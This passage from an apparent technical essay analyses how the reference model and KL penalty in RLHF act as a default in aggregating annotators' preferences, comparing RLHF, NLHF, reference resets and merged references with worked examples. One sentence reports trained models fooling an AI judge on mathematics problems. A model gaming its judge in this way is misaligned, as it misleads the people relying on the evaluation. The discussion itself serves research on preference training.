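Suppose c appears in the comparison pool about 22,000 times as often as a or b. The fitted rewards of a and b then depend almost entirely on their comparisons with c. Both almost always lose, but b loses slightly less often because the minority loves it. The fitted reward of b is therefore about 0.48 higher than that of a, although 73% of people would choose a over b in a direct comparison.

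This mistake does harm only because training cannot reach c, which has by far the highest reward. The reference almost never produces c, and the KL limit of log 2 allows little more than moving probability between a and b. RLHF puts nearly all the probability on b, for an average utility of about 0.001. Putting it on a would give about 0.1, so the distortion is roughly 100. NLHF would favour a, because it uses the direct comparison.

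At η = 20, a minority of two in a hundred million can cause a loss by a factor of more than two million. This worst case is artificial, since annotators would have to be almost infallible about large differences and a developer would need an enormous dataset to measure such rare choices. The mismatch between the pool and the reference also matters. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the comparisons come from the reference itself, and developers often collect them from a similar model. Without a KL limit, the distortion of RLHF grows no faster than the square of η.

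The benchmark also takes the default as given. A method that put all the probability on a would have a distortion of about 1, a perfect score, although c would serve people ten times better. The full loss is the product of two ratios:

(best anywhere / best within the limit) × (best within the limit / achieved).

In the example these are 10 and 100, and only the second counts as distortion. If the limit were zero, every method would return the reference and score perfectly, however badly the reference served people. The η/2 guarantee is therefore a good reason to prefer NLHF once developers have chosen a reference and a limit, but it doesn't justify either choice.

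### Replacing the default

The reference can change. According to Lambert, it can also be a checkpoint from earlier reinforcement learning. Resetting the reference after each of k rounds on the same comparisons has the same effect as dividing β by k, as the earlier example of repeated rounds showed and Ackermann and colleagues also derive. For the least likely response in the last row of the first table, the share of annotators needed at β = 0.1 falls from 99.7% after one round to 77% after five and 64% after ten.

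No annotator has changed their mind in the meantime. The number of stages is thus part of the voting rule, even if developers think of it as an engineering detail. When each stage uses new comparisons instead, their effects on the log-odds add up while the original default still counts once. It fades if successive panels agree and persists if they cancel each other out. (With NLHF, the order of the panels matters as well.)

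In theory, repeatedly replacing the reference model weakens the safeguard as much as it weakens the status quo, because the optimum is the same as with a smaller β. But real training doesn't reach the optimum, so the result also depends on the path training takes. Ackermann and colleagues found that resetting the reference during training on a summarization task led to policies for which the reward model was more accurate. They attribute this to flatter optima, where a small change to the policy changes the reward only slightly.

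They then dropped the reference penalty and instead penalized the squared size of the gradient, which steers training towards flat regions. This beat the KL penalty in their RLHF experiments and prevented models from fooling an AI judge on mathematics problems. Their theory assumes continuous actions, whereas text is discrete, and it doesn't rule out flat regions where the reward is wrong. Still, the results suggest that a safeguard against reward errors need not favour the starting model's opinions, which weakens one of the better arguments for a strong default.

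He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, take a middle course. They penalize divergence from both the starting model and the current policy, with weights α and 1 − α. This is equivalent to a single reference proportional to

(starting model)^α × (current policy)^(1 − α).

If every step reached its optimum on the same rewards, the process would settle at the same policy as an ordinary penalty of weight αβ. With α = 0.1, the starting model would keep only as much influence as it has under a penalty one tenth the size. In a helpfulness test judged by another language model, their version beat the starting model 88.4% of the time, compared with 80.9% for the standard method. They conclude that developers should treat the reference penalty as optional, depending on the task.

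### Combining several references

Aminian and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models*, object to relying on one reference because it offers a narrow range of knowledge and style, passes on its own quirks and ignores other available models. They penalize a weighted average of the divergences from several references, with weights αᵢ that sum to one, and prove that the optimum is

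π(y) ∝ ρ₁(y)^α₁ × ρ₂(y)^α₂ × … × exp(r(y)/β).

The proof works because the average of log ρᵢ(y) is the logarithm of a weighted geometric mean. The references therefore combine into one, and everything said so far about a single reference applies to it.

Merging reference models with a geometric mean favours compromise responses. Suppose one model answers the dinner question with lasagne, curry and risotto at probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and another at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. With equal weights, the merged reference gives them 0.31, 0.38 and 0.31, so curry becomes the default although it was neither model's most likely answer. A response that one model almost never gives also gets a low merged probability, even if the other models give it often. If its probabilities under two models are 0.9 and 10⁻²⁰, their geometric mean is about 10⁻¹⁰. If any model gives a response zero probability, the merged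 reference does too.

Aminian and colleagues take the weights on the reference models as given, but somebody has to choose them. That choice is a second aggregation problem, with the models as voters. Equal weights would count a pretrained base twice if two of the models were built on it. Annotators could vote on the weights, but that vote would need its own rule and perhaps its own default. Developers' options may also be limited in practice. Liu and colleagues tried stronger models as DPO references and found that they helped only when they were compatible with the model being trained. This compatibility probably comes from a similar architecture or similar pretraining text.

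### Whose judgments the default contains

At least three groups have shaped the usual reference model: the people who wrote the pretraining text, the people who wrote the demonstrations, and the developers who selected both.

The default is drawn from the writing of millions of people, far more than any panel of annotators. If the annotators are few or unrepresentative, the default limits how far their preferences can shift the model. That writing also includes examples of how people explain, argue and joke, which annotators could hardly convey through comparisons.

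The people whose writing shaped the default were not choosing how an assistant should answer. Someone who quotes an opinion in order to attack it still makes its words more common. Writers also have very unequal influence, because it depends on how much they wrote and how often others copied it. Longer responses accumulate larger differences in log-probability under the reference model, so the weight of this influence also depends on the length of the answer.

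Demonstrators have a better claim to set the default, because they were at least asked to write good answers, which takes more thought than picking one of two. But there are few of them, and they usually follow the developer's instructions. Treating their work as the default also means that their judgments take effect unless enough other people object, a privilege that annotators lack.

Developers can argue that they are responsible for the product and have tested the reference, while an annotator answers to nobody for the result. The difficulty is how much power this gives them. If the rewards are finite, a developer can obtain any policy that gives every response some probability by choosing

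ρ(y) ∝ π(y) exp(−r(y)/β).

In the dinner question, lasagne, curry and risotto have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and β = 1. A developer who wants the final answers to be 80% lasagne, 15% curry and 5% risotto needs a reference model that gives them about 93%, 6% and 1%. Training would raise the odds of risotto, as the annotators wished, and the developer could truthfully say that the model had learned from human preferences, even though the developer had picked the final policy in advance.

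Few developers could calculate such a reference for real prompts, and a developer who wanted to dictate answers would have easier ways to do it. The more realistic concern is that nobody notices how much the default decided. If developers fixed the reference, β and the number of stages before collecting comparisons, they could not adjust them to suit the votes. They could also publish the reference odds between the compared responses, so that anyone could work out the majority each challenger needed.

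Under DPO, a reference shaped by an earlier panel's preferences is an older reference multiplied by a factor that reflects those preferences. The earlier panel's input might give the default more authority, as a past vote does for an existing law, but the chain of references still starts with a pretrained model that nobody voted for.

The reference is a better guide to whether an answer is competent than to which competent answer people prefer. Yet at β = 0.1, its probabilities can differ so much between two competent answers that one needs a 99% majority to overtake the other. Much as Xiao and colleagues did with their filter, developers could use the reference only to screen out bad responses, then give the remaining candidates equal starting probabilities. They would still have to decide which answers are competent enough to keep, and people who disagree about the answers may disagree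 about that too.
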